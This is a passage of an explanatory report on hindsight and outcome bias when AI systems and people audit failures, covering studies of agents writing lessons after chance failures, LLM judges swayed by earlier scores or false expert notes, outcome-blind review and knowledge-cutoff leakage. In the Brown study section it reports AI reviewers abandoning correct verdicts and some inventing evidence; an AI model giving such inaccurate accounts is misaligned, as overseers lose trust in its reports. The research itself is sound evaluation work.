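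These results show that some current models can disregard a stated outcome when the case is simple and the instruction is clear. They are weaker evidence about audits, because the situations are public and may have been in the models' training data, and because they contain little evidence for a reviewer to reinterpret. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which statements in a 150-word account mattered, and the record of an agent's run contains far more material to reinterpret in this way. Jhang cites one study closer to practice, in which Matsuura and colleagues (2026) had models judge clinical timelines and found shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

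### A sound choice that fails by chance

An agent reviewing its own failed run, much like an auditor, has to decide whether the failure calls for a change. Many agents now write short "lessons" after each run and read them before later runs. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents mistake bad luck for a bad decision when they write these lessons.

Nakayashiki built 256 artificial tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task offered two tools that cost the same and differed only in how reliable they had been. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its recent runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Based on these records alone, a single failure was never a reason to switch tools. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to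 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%.

A model read a scripted run in which an agent chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and then hit a temporary error. The model then wrote a lesson from this run, using almost the exact instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run after receiving the full reliability record, a statement that the last run had failed, and the lesson. Other sessions received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, or a lesson written from a run in which the same choice had succeeded. Nakayashiki fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it on 11 models, collecting 90,084 valid answers across all conditions.

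The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs when given the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% when given the irrelevant note or the lesson from the success. All these sessions included the news that the last run had failed, so that news made almost no difference without a lesson written from the failure. The failure lesson contained no information about the tools that wasn't already in the session.

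In half the tasks, the record stated that failures were independent, one-off events, and the lesson raised the share of worse choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the record did not say this, and the share rose by about 18 points. A model could then reasonably suspect that the better tool had just broken down, so only the 4-point rise is a clear measure of error.

The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the conditions used to measure it. The effect was small for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, at about 5 and 3 points. The other six models account for most of the average effect. The table shows how often each of these six chose the worse tool after a chance failure. Its last two columns show the results of two changes to the instructions for writing lessons.

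| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant note | Lesson, writer told to judge the decision | Lesson, same instruction for success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
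| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The first change added three sentences instructing the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, not to treat a single outcome as proof either way, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. An audit of avoidable error should apply this standard, but stating it removed only about a third of the effect. It clearly helped three of the six models.

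The second change worked better, clearly helping five of the six. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures, and the one for failures tells the writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it. Nakayashiki replaced both with a single instruction that allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. This changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Nakayashiki suggests that the original instruction may cause the problem by implying that something was at fault. An audit form with a field for the "root cause" of a failure implies the same, and it would be easy to add "no change needed" as a possible answer.

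Either change to the instructions might also make a model less likely to notice a tool that has really broken. Nobody knows whether it would, because every failure in the experiment was a temporary error.

Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work, models repeated that choice in 0.4% of next runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Emergency doctors behaved differently in the chest-pain case, where a good outcome tripled the share who found poor care adequate. But Nakayashiki measured the models' next choice, not how they judged the previous one. A model could have rated the lucky decision as good and still picked the better tool, because it had the reliability record. The scripted agent also gave a reason for the good choice but none for the bad one, so the two kinds of run differed in more than the quality of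 the choice.

Judging by their lessons, the models seem to have made more than one kind of mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Nakayashiki also prints three lessons that misled their readers. All three recommended switching to the other tool after an error during a run, which can be good advice, but the next session applied it to its first choice in a new run, before any error had happened. Part of the 11.6% may therefore come from careless use of a lesson rather than a wrong verdict on the original decision.

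### Low scores and false warnings

Auditors often know how badly an output scored before they read it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight older models grade 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a failing score for an earlier attempt. The researchers had picked that score at random.

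Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change. The effect was weakest for code review, averaging about 0.05 points across the models.

Nobody told the models that the earlier scores were random, so they could reasonably have treated a low score as some evidence of a weak text. A reviewer who did so would grade more harshly after a score of 1.0 than after 3.9. On the creative-writing task that the researchers examined most closely, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. It made some difference on a summarisation task.

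Earlier verdicts can also stop a reviewer from correcting mistakes. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 commercial messages that another model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the wrong label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. In a second set, it labelled 167 messages correctly when it saw no earlier verdict, but changed its answer on 17 of them when the prompt presented a wrong label as the earlier verdict.

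A warning to disregard such information prevented the loss of accuracy in the second set, but it did not reduce the effect on the one summary where Kapetanovic and colleagues tested it with numerical scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that effect from a drop of 0.43 points to 0.63.

The models in that study had only the text. Reviewers with tools can check for themselves, which should make them harder to mislead. Brown and colleagues tested this with four models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, on five sets of agent runs where automatic checks had established whether the agent succeeded. Each model judged a run three times, then three more times with an added note that contradicted its majority verdict from the first round. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident that the agent had left some requirements unmet,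 or had met them all.

False notes overturned up to 40% of a model's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a database. The reviewer queried the database and confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the run because of a false note. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

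On four of the five sets of runs, claims of failure in the notes distorted the models' reviews more than claims of success. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repairs, where the records often contained passing tests. The stronger effect of failure claims matters for audits of mistakes because reviewers have nearly always been told of a failure before they start.

Brown and colleagues had three models compare the overturned verdicts with the originals. These models classified 75% of Opus 4.7's reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's as "over-trust", meaning that the reviewer investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two open-weight reviewers more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifiers and also broke ties, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

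The two Claude models changed their verdicts slightly more often on runs where they took more steps, although this may only be because difficult runs need more steps and leave more room for doubt. Either way, a long review that looks careful is not proof that the note did not influence the reviewer.

In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked which types of error they contained. It marked many more types when a note asserted that an error was present than when the note asked it to check for the error. The effect was also larger when the note said "definitely" instead of "might", and when it came from a domain expert instead of another model. So a developer should ask the reviewer whether the agent searched badly instead of stating that it did.

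The best remedy Brown and colleagues tried was to tell the reviewer that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With this instruction, the share of its correct verdicts that Sonnet 4.6 reversed fell from 18% to 5%. But notes can also be right, and the share of its wrong verdicts that it reversed fell too, from 30% to 12%.

Brown and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, but whether the benefit outweighs it depends on how often the reviewer is right when a note contradicts it. If the reviewer would have been right in 80 of 100 such cases, then without the instruction it abandons about 14 correct verdicts and corrects 6 wrong ones, ending with about 72 correct. With the instruction it abandons 4 and corrects about 2, ending with about 78. At these rates, the instruction helps whenever the reviewer would have been right in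 more than about 58% of the disputed cases.

### How far to trust a model that knows the outcome

The false notes differ from a real audit, in which the reported outcome is true. A model reviewing the forecast about the bill is right to accept that the bill failed, but it errs if it concludes that a better forecaster would have expected the failure. Nakayashiki's experiment is closer to a real audit, because the failure did happen in the run that the model reviewed and was due only to chance. Three of the 11 models passed that test without making a single worse choice, which is better than most human groups have done in comparable experiments.

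But a model that does well on one test can do badly on another. GPT-6.1 Sol made no errors in Nakayashiki's tasks, but moved 46 points towards the outcome in Jhang's when nobody told it to set the outcome aside. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the outcome in Jhang's everyday situations when told to, but chose the worse tool in one run out of eight after reading its own lesson. Neither Jhang nor Nakayashiki asked a model to read a long record and decide whether a failure had been avoidable. For now, the evidence supports using the strongest current models as informed auditors only with explicit instructions about the outcome, and only after testing each model on the kind of case it will audit.

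Such tests are cheap compared with experiments on people. Nakayashiki's main run cost $543. A developer could include some failures known to be bad luck in an audit and count how often the model recommends a change. The developer could also have the model review the same case in separate sessions with the ending reversed. If the bill passes in one version and fails in the other, and nothing else differs, any change in the verdict on the forecast comes from the ending. This only works if the rest of the record doesn't reveal the true ending and the model didn't learn it in training.

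Separate sessions are also safer when a model has many failures to review. Yao et al. (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, describe an experiment by Temkit in which the positive or negative tone of earlier turns shifted the later judgments of 12 models. The shift was largest for items the model was unsure about. A model that reviews fifty failures in one conversation may therefore judge the last ones by a different standard from the first.

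A model can give the same verdict for both endings and still be too harsh. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of psychiatric records, compares a model's error counts with those of human annotators. The model flagged 262 errors in 52 summaries, and the annotators upheld only 39 of them. The model and the annotators agreed much more about which summaries contained any error and which had more errors than others. A reviewer like this can help a developer decide which failures to examine first, but its list of errors would greatly overstate how much the system got wrong.

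## Can reviewers be kept from knowing the outcome?

Warnings do little to stop people from using an outcome they already know, and instructions help only some AI models. An auditor can instead use an *outcome-blind review*, in which the assessor isn't told how the case ended and can't infer it from the file. Some of the emergency doctors in Plaum and colleagues' study judged cases this way, but they read short written summaries. An auditor has to start from a real record, which usually contains many clues to the outcome.

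### An outcome-blind audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the 90% forecast about the parliamentary bill was careless. The auditor needs a case manager, who prepares the files but does not judge the forecast, and several reviewers who have not followed the news about the bill.

1. The case manager freezes the information set. This means saving the pages that the model could have found before its forecast, the time at which each version appeared, and the model's own searches and reasoning. The report from 20 March stays out.
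2. The case manager removes the outcome and its traces. The missed vote and the Brier score are easy to find. A folder called "failed forecasts" or a developer's worried comment in the log is easier to overlook.
3. The case manager mixes the file with *control cases*, which are comparable forecasts that turned out well, and prepares them all in the same way.
4. Each reviewer, working alone, records whether the forecast had a serious flaw, what it was, and what probability the evidence supported.
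5. The case manager reveals the outcome only after storing these answers. Reviewers may then add comments or change their minds, but the original answers stay on record.

The probabilities from step 4 are estimates of q that the outcome has not influenced. If the reviewers put the bill's chances between 80% and 88%, the model's 90% was reasonable even though the bill failed. If they say 45%, the model was badly overconfident. The auditor needs the probability as well as the verdict, because a reviewer may find the model's search careless and still arrive at 88%, in which case the carelessness was a real flaw but did almost no harm to this forecast.

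Some radiologists use a lighter version of step 5 when they study interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening and before the next one. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each woman's screening images before her later diagnostic images "to limit hindsight bias". This hid the tumour's position from them at first, but they knew that every woman in the review had developed cancer.

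### Who writes the case file

Clinical trials have long used assessors who don't know which treatment a patient received. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, explain why this is not enough. They describe a committee that decides whether a patient suffered a harmful event, based on a description by a researcher who knows the treatment. The researcher may play some symptoms up and others down, which slants the description the committee judges. Blinding therefore requires both that the assessors don't know the treatment and that the material they read hasn't been influenced by anyone's knowledge of it.

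An incident report about an AI system can cause the same problem. An engineer who knows that the bill failed might write that the model "missed a warning about the coalition" and leave out a dozen articles predicting an easy vote. The report would still be slanted if the result were deleted, so reviewers should work from the original log and pages, or from a summary by someone who doesn't know the outcome. Since the case manager does know it, the rules for what to remove should be written beforehand and apply equally to failures and controls.

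Sometimes blinding is impossible. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of blood-transfusion policies for patients with internal bleeding, in which all the staff knew the policy because each hospital applied the same one to every patient. To make the outcome harder to misjudge, the researchers counted further bleeding only if an internal examination, surgery or a scan showed active bleeding, and ignored less direct signs such as vomiting blood. They may have missed a few patients who were too ill to examine. An AI auditor could similarly replace "was the search adequate?" with "did the model open any article about the coalition's position?" Knowing the outcome can hardly change the answer to such a narrow question, but an auditor who asks only narrow questions will miss flaws that nobody thought to list.

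In another trial, doctors who knew which treatment each patient had received decided whether the patient needed fluid drained from the chest again. They could decide alone if an X-ray showed fluid filling at least a third of the space around the lung. Otherwise, they needed the agreement of a colleague who did not know the treatment. Similarly, a reviewer who knows the outcome of an AI's mistake could decide alone that a multiplication was wrong, but would need the agreement of a colleague who does not know the outcome to call a forecast careless.

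### Why the file has to contain successes

If reviewers know that a file contains only failures, deleting the results doesn't hide the outcomes from them. The selection of cases can also reveal outcomes in less obvious ways. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this "logical leakage" in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. *Leakage* means that knowledge from after a decision reaches a reviewer or model that is supposed to lack it. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way.

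Similarly, reviewers who received the bill's file on 20 March and knew the question had resolved could infer that the bill had passed, because only a vote in favour could settle the question before the deadline. An auditor should therefore use only questions for which either answer would be known by the time of the review.

Controls should resemble the failures in topic, length and stated probability, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. The proportion of failures also affects reviewers' estimates. If half the files are failures, a reviewer who knows this has good reason to estimate the bill's chances at well below 90%, even if only one in ten of the model's 90% forecasts fails. The case manager can keep the proportion secret and ask reviewers what the evidence supported on the day of the forecast. Matching the actual failure rate would avoid the problem, but it requires nine successes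 for every failure.

Radiologists have tried several degrees of blinding. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, review studies that looked back at the last normal screening before an interval cancer. Some put the old images into radiologists' routine work, so the radiologists didn't know they were part of a review. More often, researchers mixed the images with normal ones. In "semi-informed" reviews, radiologists knew that each woman had developed cancer but not where. A pilot study found that informed radiologists classified some of the old images as positive more often than those who saw them in routine work. A company that already checks a sample of its AI system's outputs every week could hide old failures in that sample the same way.

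### An invented example

Suppose a company reviews 100 failed runs of an AI agent and 100 matched successes. These figures are invented:

| | Serious flaw found in failures | Serious flaw found in successes |
|---|---|---|
| Blind reviewers | 60% | 45% |
| Informed reviewers | 85% | not reviewed |

The gap between 85% and 60% measures how much knowing the outcome changed the verdicts, provided that both groups of reviewers were equally skilled and read the same files. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because a reviewer who knows that a payment went out twice knows where to look and may find a real fault that the blind reviewers missed. To check, the company could ask new blind reviewers about the step where the informed reviewers found a fault ("is there an error here?") and include similar questions about steps from the successes.

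The flaws appear in 60% of failures and 45% of successes, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points either way, so the company can barely rule out that there is no difference.

The 45% may include real mistakes that happened to cause no harm. An agent that deletes a database without making a backup has made a serious mistake even if nobody needs the backup. If a flaw raises the risk of failure from 5% to 15%, most of the runs that contain it will still end well. But the reviewers may also be too strict, calling a harmless shortcut a serious flaw. We can't tell from the 45% alone which explanation is right, so someone has to check whether the flaws that reviewers name raise the risk of failure.

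Suppose the agent fails in 10% of all its runs, and the successes in the sample are typical. Then about 13% of runs with a serious flaw fail, compared with 7.5% of runs without one. Even if the flaws cause the whole difference, removing them all would lower the failure rate from 10% to 7.5%, preventing about a quarter of the failures. A manager who read only that reviewers who knew the outcome had found serious flaws in 85% of failures would expect removing the flaws to prevent far more of them.

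The empty cell in the table also matters because good outcomes can hide faults, as in the chest-pain case that Plaum and colleagues gave to doctors. If informed reviewers found serious flaws in only 30% of the successes, the rate they reported would be 55 percentage points higher for failures than for successes. The flaws would seem to explain most of the failures.

### What blind radiologists marked in healthy women

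Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, carried out a real audit with a similar design. Five outside radiologists read 239 old screening examinations without knowing what had happened next. Cancer later appeared in 110 of the women, 91 of them at the following screening. Another 90 had normal results at both screenings, and 39 had received false alarms.

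At least two radiologists marked something in 42.9% of the examinations that came before a cancer found at the next screening, and in 47.8% of the examinations of women with normal results. The two rates are not strictly comparable because, according to the study's abstract, a mark in a cancer case counted only if it was at the site of the later cancer, while a mark anywhere counted for a healthy woman. The threshold was also low, since it included findings that a radiologist considered "probably benign". But without the healthy women, the 42.9% might have looked like the share of cancers that careful radiologists should have caught.

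The same radiologists then learned the diagnoses and agreed that the original readers had missed 18.7% of the cancers found at the next screening, less than half the blind figure. Informed reviewers usually find more errors, but these used a stricter standard, which required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer. They also discussed only the 57 examinations in which at least one of them had marked something while blind, and the other 53 automatically counted as not missed. An AI audit could copy this rule by letting informed reviewers confirm or reject flaws found during blind review, but not add new ones.

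The radiologists also disagreed widely, with one marking 45 of the 91 examinations and another marking 16. A single blind reviewer may be free of hindsight bias but still far too strict or too lenient, so an audit needs several.

### AI reviewers that learned the outcome in training

Deleting the outcome from a file may not blind an AI reviewer, because the outcome may be in the model's training data. Developers usually state a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when that data is supposed to end. For events before the cutoff, an auditor might tell the model to use only information available when the forecast was made. Several studies have tested whether this instruction works.

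*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first checked that three older models knew a fact, then asked them about it as if it were an earlier date. In one task, the models had to predict a large technology company's share price a year ahead, and an answer within 3% of the real price counted as leakage. When the prompt only gave an earlier date as the present, 87% of GPT-4o's answers leaked. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut this to 7%, but 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers still leaked.

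GPT-4o got its low figure by giving wild answers that missed the true price, not by reasoning like someone in the past. With the instruction, the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' rose from about $72 to $491. Such answers would make it useless as a reviewer.

In another task, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the dates of about 300 unforeseeable events, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. Given the instruction and a cutoff one year before the event, it gave the correct date 3.5% of the time, compared with 38% when the cutoff was one week before. Many AI forecasts concern events only days or weeks away, where leakage was worst.

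*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for knowledge that affects a forecast without appearing in the answer. Nine models were given 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 had resolved before all the models' cutoffs, and the rest resolved after them. The models were much more accurate on the older questions. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap on average, but 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

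Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the older questions were not much easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, did better (0.136) than GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September (0.204). On questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

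An auditor can't confirm that a model was blind to the outcome by checking that its explanation mentions nothing from after the forecast. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of written explanations mentioned no later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

Jhang found that some current models could ignore an outcome stated in the prompt. Knowledge from training may be harder to ignore because nothing marks it as the outcome. For example, a model trained on text about a war that continued may treat the continuation as predictable, without identifying that text as the source of its judgment.

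### What a date on the file can do

A reviewer may also know what a period was like without remembering the particular outcome. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models on 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy, each containing only the figures published by that month. For each snapshot, the models wrote eight hypotheses about where markets were heading. Jia compared the share of pessimistic hypotheses in 11 crisis months, such as those after the bank failures of September 2008, with the share in 36 calm months.

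Jia gave the models the same data in several versions, including one with no date or other identifying context and one that added only the date. Adding the date significantly increased the contrast between crisis and calm months in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. It had no clear effect in the three models from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. In another version, Jia labelled the data with a date 66 months off. The models' pessimism tended to follow the false date, most strongly in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the effect was almost 50 percentage points.

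So a case manager should consider removing dates from files that an AI model will review. This won't always be enough, because for GPT-5.4-mini the other identifying context had a larger effect (19 points) than the date (14 points). Jia stresses that masking a date removes the trigger but leaves the model's knowledge in place. A full test of a mid-priced commercial model cost between $19 and $30, so a developer can afford to test each candidate reviewer. The developer should test the exact version it will use, because running one Qwen model's weights at a different numerical precision reduced the date effect from 19 points to 6, which was no longer clearly different from zero.

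### Older models and frozen sources

The surest remedy is to use a reviewer model that finished training before the outcome happened. A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what it knows. Jia measured how far each model's recall of market outcomes extended and found that five of the seven models with an official cutoff stopped recalling outcomes before that date, by up to eight months. Paleka and colleagues give an example of a model that may have known about an event after its cutoff. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when told in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed such a meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the model's release date as the safe limit, as long as nobody later adds news to its standing instructions.

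It is easy to keep the outcome of a recent failure from an AI reviewer. A developer reviewing a forecast from last month can use a model released before the question resolved, and keep a copy of that model for later audits. For a failure from three years ago, models trained before the outcome may be too weak to judge the case. Private cases are less of a problem, because a company's billing logs are unlikely to be in any public model's training data.

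A model that hasn't been told the outcome can still find it if it can search the web, even with a filter for older pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports a test of Google's date filter on 393 resolved forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated old pages, and others showed links to newer stories beside an old article. A language model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with pages free of leaked information and 0.10 with pages that stated or strongly hinted at the answer.

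Saving dated copies of pages solves most of this, but the search engine may also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found results about US politics ranked prominently, although the date became politically famous only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. They suggest searching a fixed collection with simple word matching or an older search model, though they accept that the results may be much worse.

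### Looking for leaks

Developers can also have a second model look for leaks. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for their forecasting system and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. It caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. They estimate that about 1.65% of all their search results leaked and show that removing every flagged answer hardly changed their average score. That result is less reassuring for an audit of a single case, because if each search result leaked independently at that rate, a reviewer who read 50 of them would see at least one leak more than half the time.

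Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the model's explanation. Their method splits the explanation into separate claims and finds when each became public. It then weights each claim by its influence on the prediction, so more influential leaks count for more. Influence is measured as the average change in the prediction when the claim is added to different combinations of the others.

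They also built a system that rejects late claims and bases its final prediction only on the rest. One task was to rank shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. The table shows the weighted share of leaked claims and how closely the predicted ranking matched the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| | Leaked share | Match with reality |
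|---|---|---|
| No instruction about dates | 17.1% | 0.54 |
| Told to use only earlier information | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| Late claims rejected | 0.1% | 0.17 |

The instruction removed most of the visible leakage but barely changed accuracy. The model probably still used information about the pandemic without mentioning it, which fits what Li and colleagues found. Accuracy fell sharply only when the model had to rely on the approved claims. Predictions of Supreme Court decisions contained almost no leaked claims, and their accuracy fell only slightly.

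Better instructions and training also help. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found less leakage with "Use only information available before" a date than with "Assume today is" that date, and less when the instruction came before the question. They also trained two small Qwen models to judge whether an answer used facts from after a cutoff, which reduced average leakage by 42 percentage points in one model and 38 in the other. Neither method guarantees that a model is blind to the outcome of a particular case.

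### Asking a copy that never saw the outcome

If the outcome appears only in the file or the conversation, a developer can remove it and give the rest to a fresh copy of the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with information about race and gender. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. The difference shows how much this information changed each answer.

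GPT-4.1's answers moved by an average of 3.9 units on a log-odds scale. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased this to 4.6, and asking what it would have said without knowing them increased it to 9.2. Adding a redacted version to the same conversation and telling the model to consider only that version gave 7.3. The answers moved closer to the truly blind ones only when the model received the reply of a copy that had never seen the information.

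Christian and Mazor did not test knowledge of outcomes, but they found that models were unreliable at removing potentially biasing information themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the requests it wrote to its copy. In an audit, a sentence such as "the government would have needed two more votes" could reveal the outcome just as easily, so someone should check the redacted file.

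An auditor should record the blind copy's answer as the verdict and treat any change by the informed model as a separate finding, because the informed model doesn't always follow the blind copy. In a test with personal disputes, GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favored the user and 76% of the time when it went against the user. This method can't hide an outcome that the model learned in training, because the copy has the same training.

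### Checking that the blinding held

After reviewers have given their verdicts, the case manager can ask them to guess each outcome, say how sure they are, and explain why. Asking earlier might make them focus on guessing outcomes during the review.

Reviewers who don't know the outcome can still guess it correctly more than half the time, since careless runs fail more often. In the invented example, a reviewer who guessed "failure" whenever they found a serious flaw would be right about 60 of the failures and 55 of the successes, or 57.5% of the time. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, the case manager should suspect a leak. The reviewers' explanations may reveal it, for example if several noticed that the logs of failed runs were shorter. The case manager can also ask someone to guess from the file names and lengths alone.

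An AI reviewer can be checked more directly. In a separate session, the auditor can ask it whether the bill passed, much as Liu and colleagues checked their models' knowledge. Jia asked each model 20 times for the outcome in a given month, and separately asked it to date an undated snapshot. A model that answers wrongly may still know the outcome, because knowledge can affect a judgment without being available on request. A correct answer may also be a guess, as with three small models in Jia's study that readily gave outcomes for past months but were right no more often than chance.

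A stronger test is to compare the model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff, as Li and colleagues did. If its probabilities are far more accurate for the earlier events, and people find both groups equally hard, the model is probably using what it remembers. The test needs many cases and can't show which individual verdicts the memory affected.

### What blinding costs

Reviewing controls takes time. Radiologists in the study by Moshina and colleagues read 239 examinations, 129 of them from women without cancer, so more than half the work went into making the other readings interpretable.

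Removing the outcome can also remove context that reviewers need to judge a run fairly. A user may explain what they wanted the agent to do only in a later complaint. If the case manager deletes that complaint, a blind reviewer may approve a run that competently completed the wrong task. The case manager can restate the request in neutral words, but should then write a similar statement for the controls.

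Some cases are too famous to disguise. Any informed adult reviewing a forecast of the 2024 US presidential election will already know who won. Changing the names and the country would hide the result but would also remove the polls and history that a forecaster should have used. The auditor can instead ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes to judge the system's forecasts of less famous events from the same period, and see whether the same faults appear. This may show, for example, that the system tends to trust polls too much, but not whether its trust in them was unreasonable in the famous case.

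Blind reviewers also can't learn why a case went wrong if the cause became known only later. They may call the forecast about the bill reasonable without hearing that the speaker fell ill. The developers need to know the cause, so an informed review should follow the blind one, with its findings kept separate from the blind verdict. Sometimes the informed review will find something that was available all along, such as a warning in the release notes that the case manager left out of the file. The case manager should then add the complete notes, make the same kind of addition to the controls, and give the new files to reviewers who have not seen the case.

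## What can be learned from auditing only the worst-scoring outputs?

A developer with thousands of outputs may prefer to sort them by score and read only the worst, because preparing blind files and control cases takes a lot of work. This finds many failures quickly, but even a forecaster who makes no mistakes will get some terrible scores.

Suppose a model gives a 95% chance to each of 1,000 events, and the evidence supports exactly 95% each time. About 50 of the events won't happen. The forecasts for those events each get a Brier score of 0.9025, where lower is better, and the others get 0.0025, so the failures are also the worst scores. A reviewer who reads only these will see about 50 confident forecasts that turned out wrong, and will probably find a warning sign in most of the files, even though no better forecast was possible from the evidence.

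### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how checking forecasts only after extreme events makes skilled forecasters look bad and anyone who always predicts disaster look good. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. A court that looks only at the earthquake can't see how often the same experts were right to give no warning.

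Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome has a part a forecaster can know and a part nobody can predict, and the unpredictable part accounts for two thirds of the variation. The perfect forecaster reports the knowable part. Another forecaster always gives the long-run average. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table shows each forecaster's average squared error.

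| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the perfect forecaster overall, but comes first when the auditor looks only at the largest outcomes.

A little algebra shows why this happens with yes-or-no events. Let q again be the probability that the information supports and p the probability that the model gives. Suppose the auditor multiplies the Brier score by a if the event happens and by b if it does not. The expected score is

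aq(1 − p)² + b(1 − q)p²,

and it is lowest when

p = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

If a and b are equal, the best answer is q, so an honest answer scores best. If the auditor gives ten times as much weight to bills that fail, the best answer for a bill with a 90% chance of passing is 47%. If the auditor looks only at bills that failed, a is zero and the best answer for every bill is 0%. In general, when the weight depends on the outcome, the best forecast is the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. Lerch and colleagues give this result, which Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011.

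If developers keep whichever version of a model did best on last month's failures, they will tend to select for pessimism, even if the model has no information about the audit.

The effect is strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. When the knowable part accounted for most of the variation in the simulated outcomes, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme outcomes. Reading only a model's wrong multiplications is therefore much less misleading than reading only its failed political forecasts.

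### Grouping by forecast

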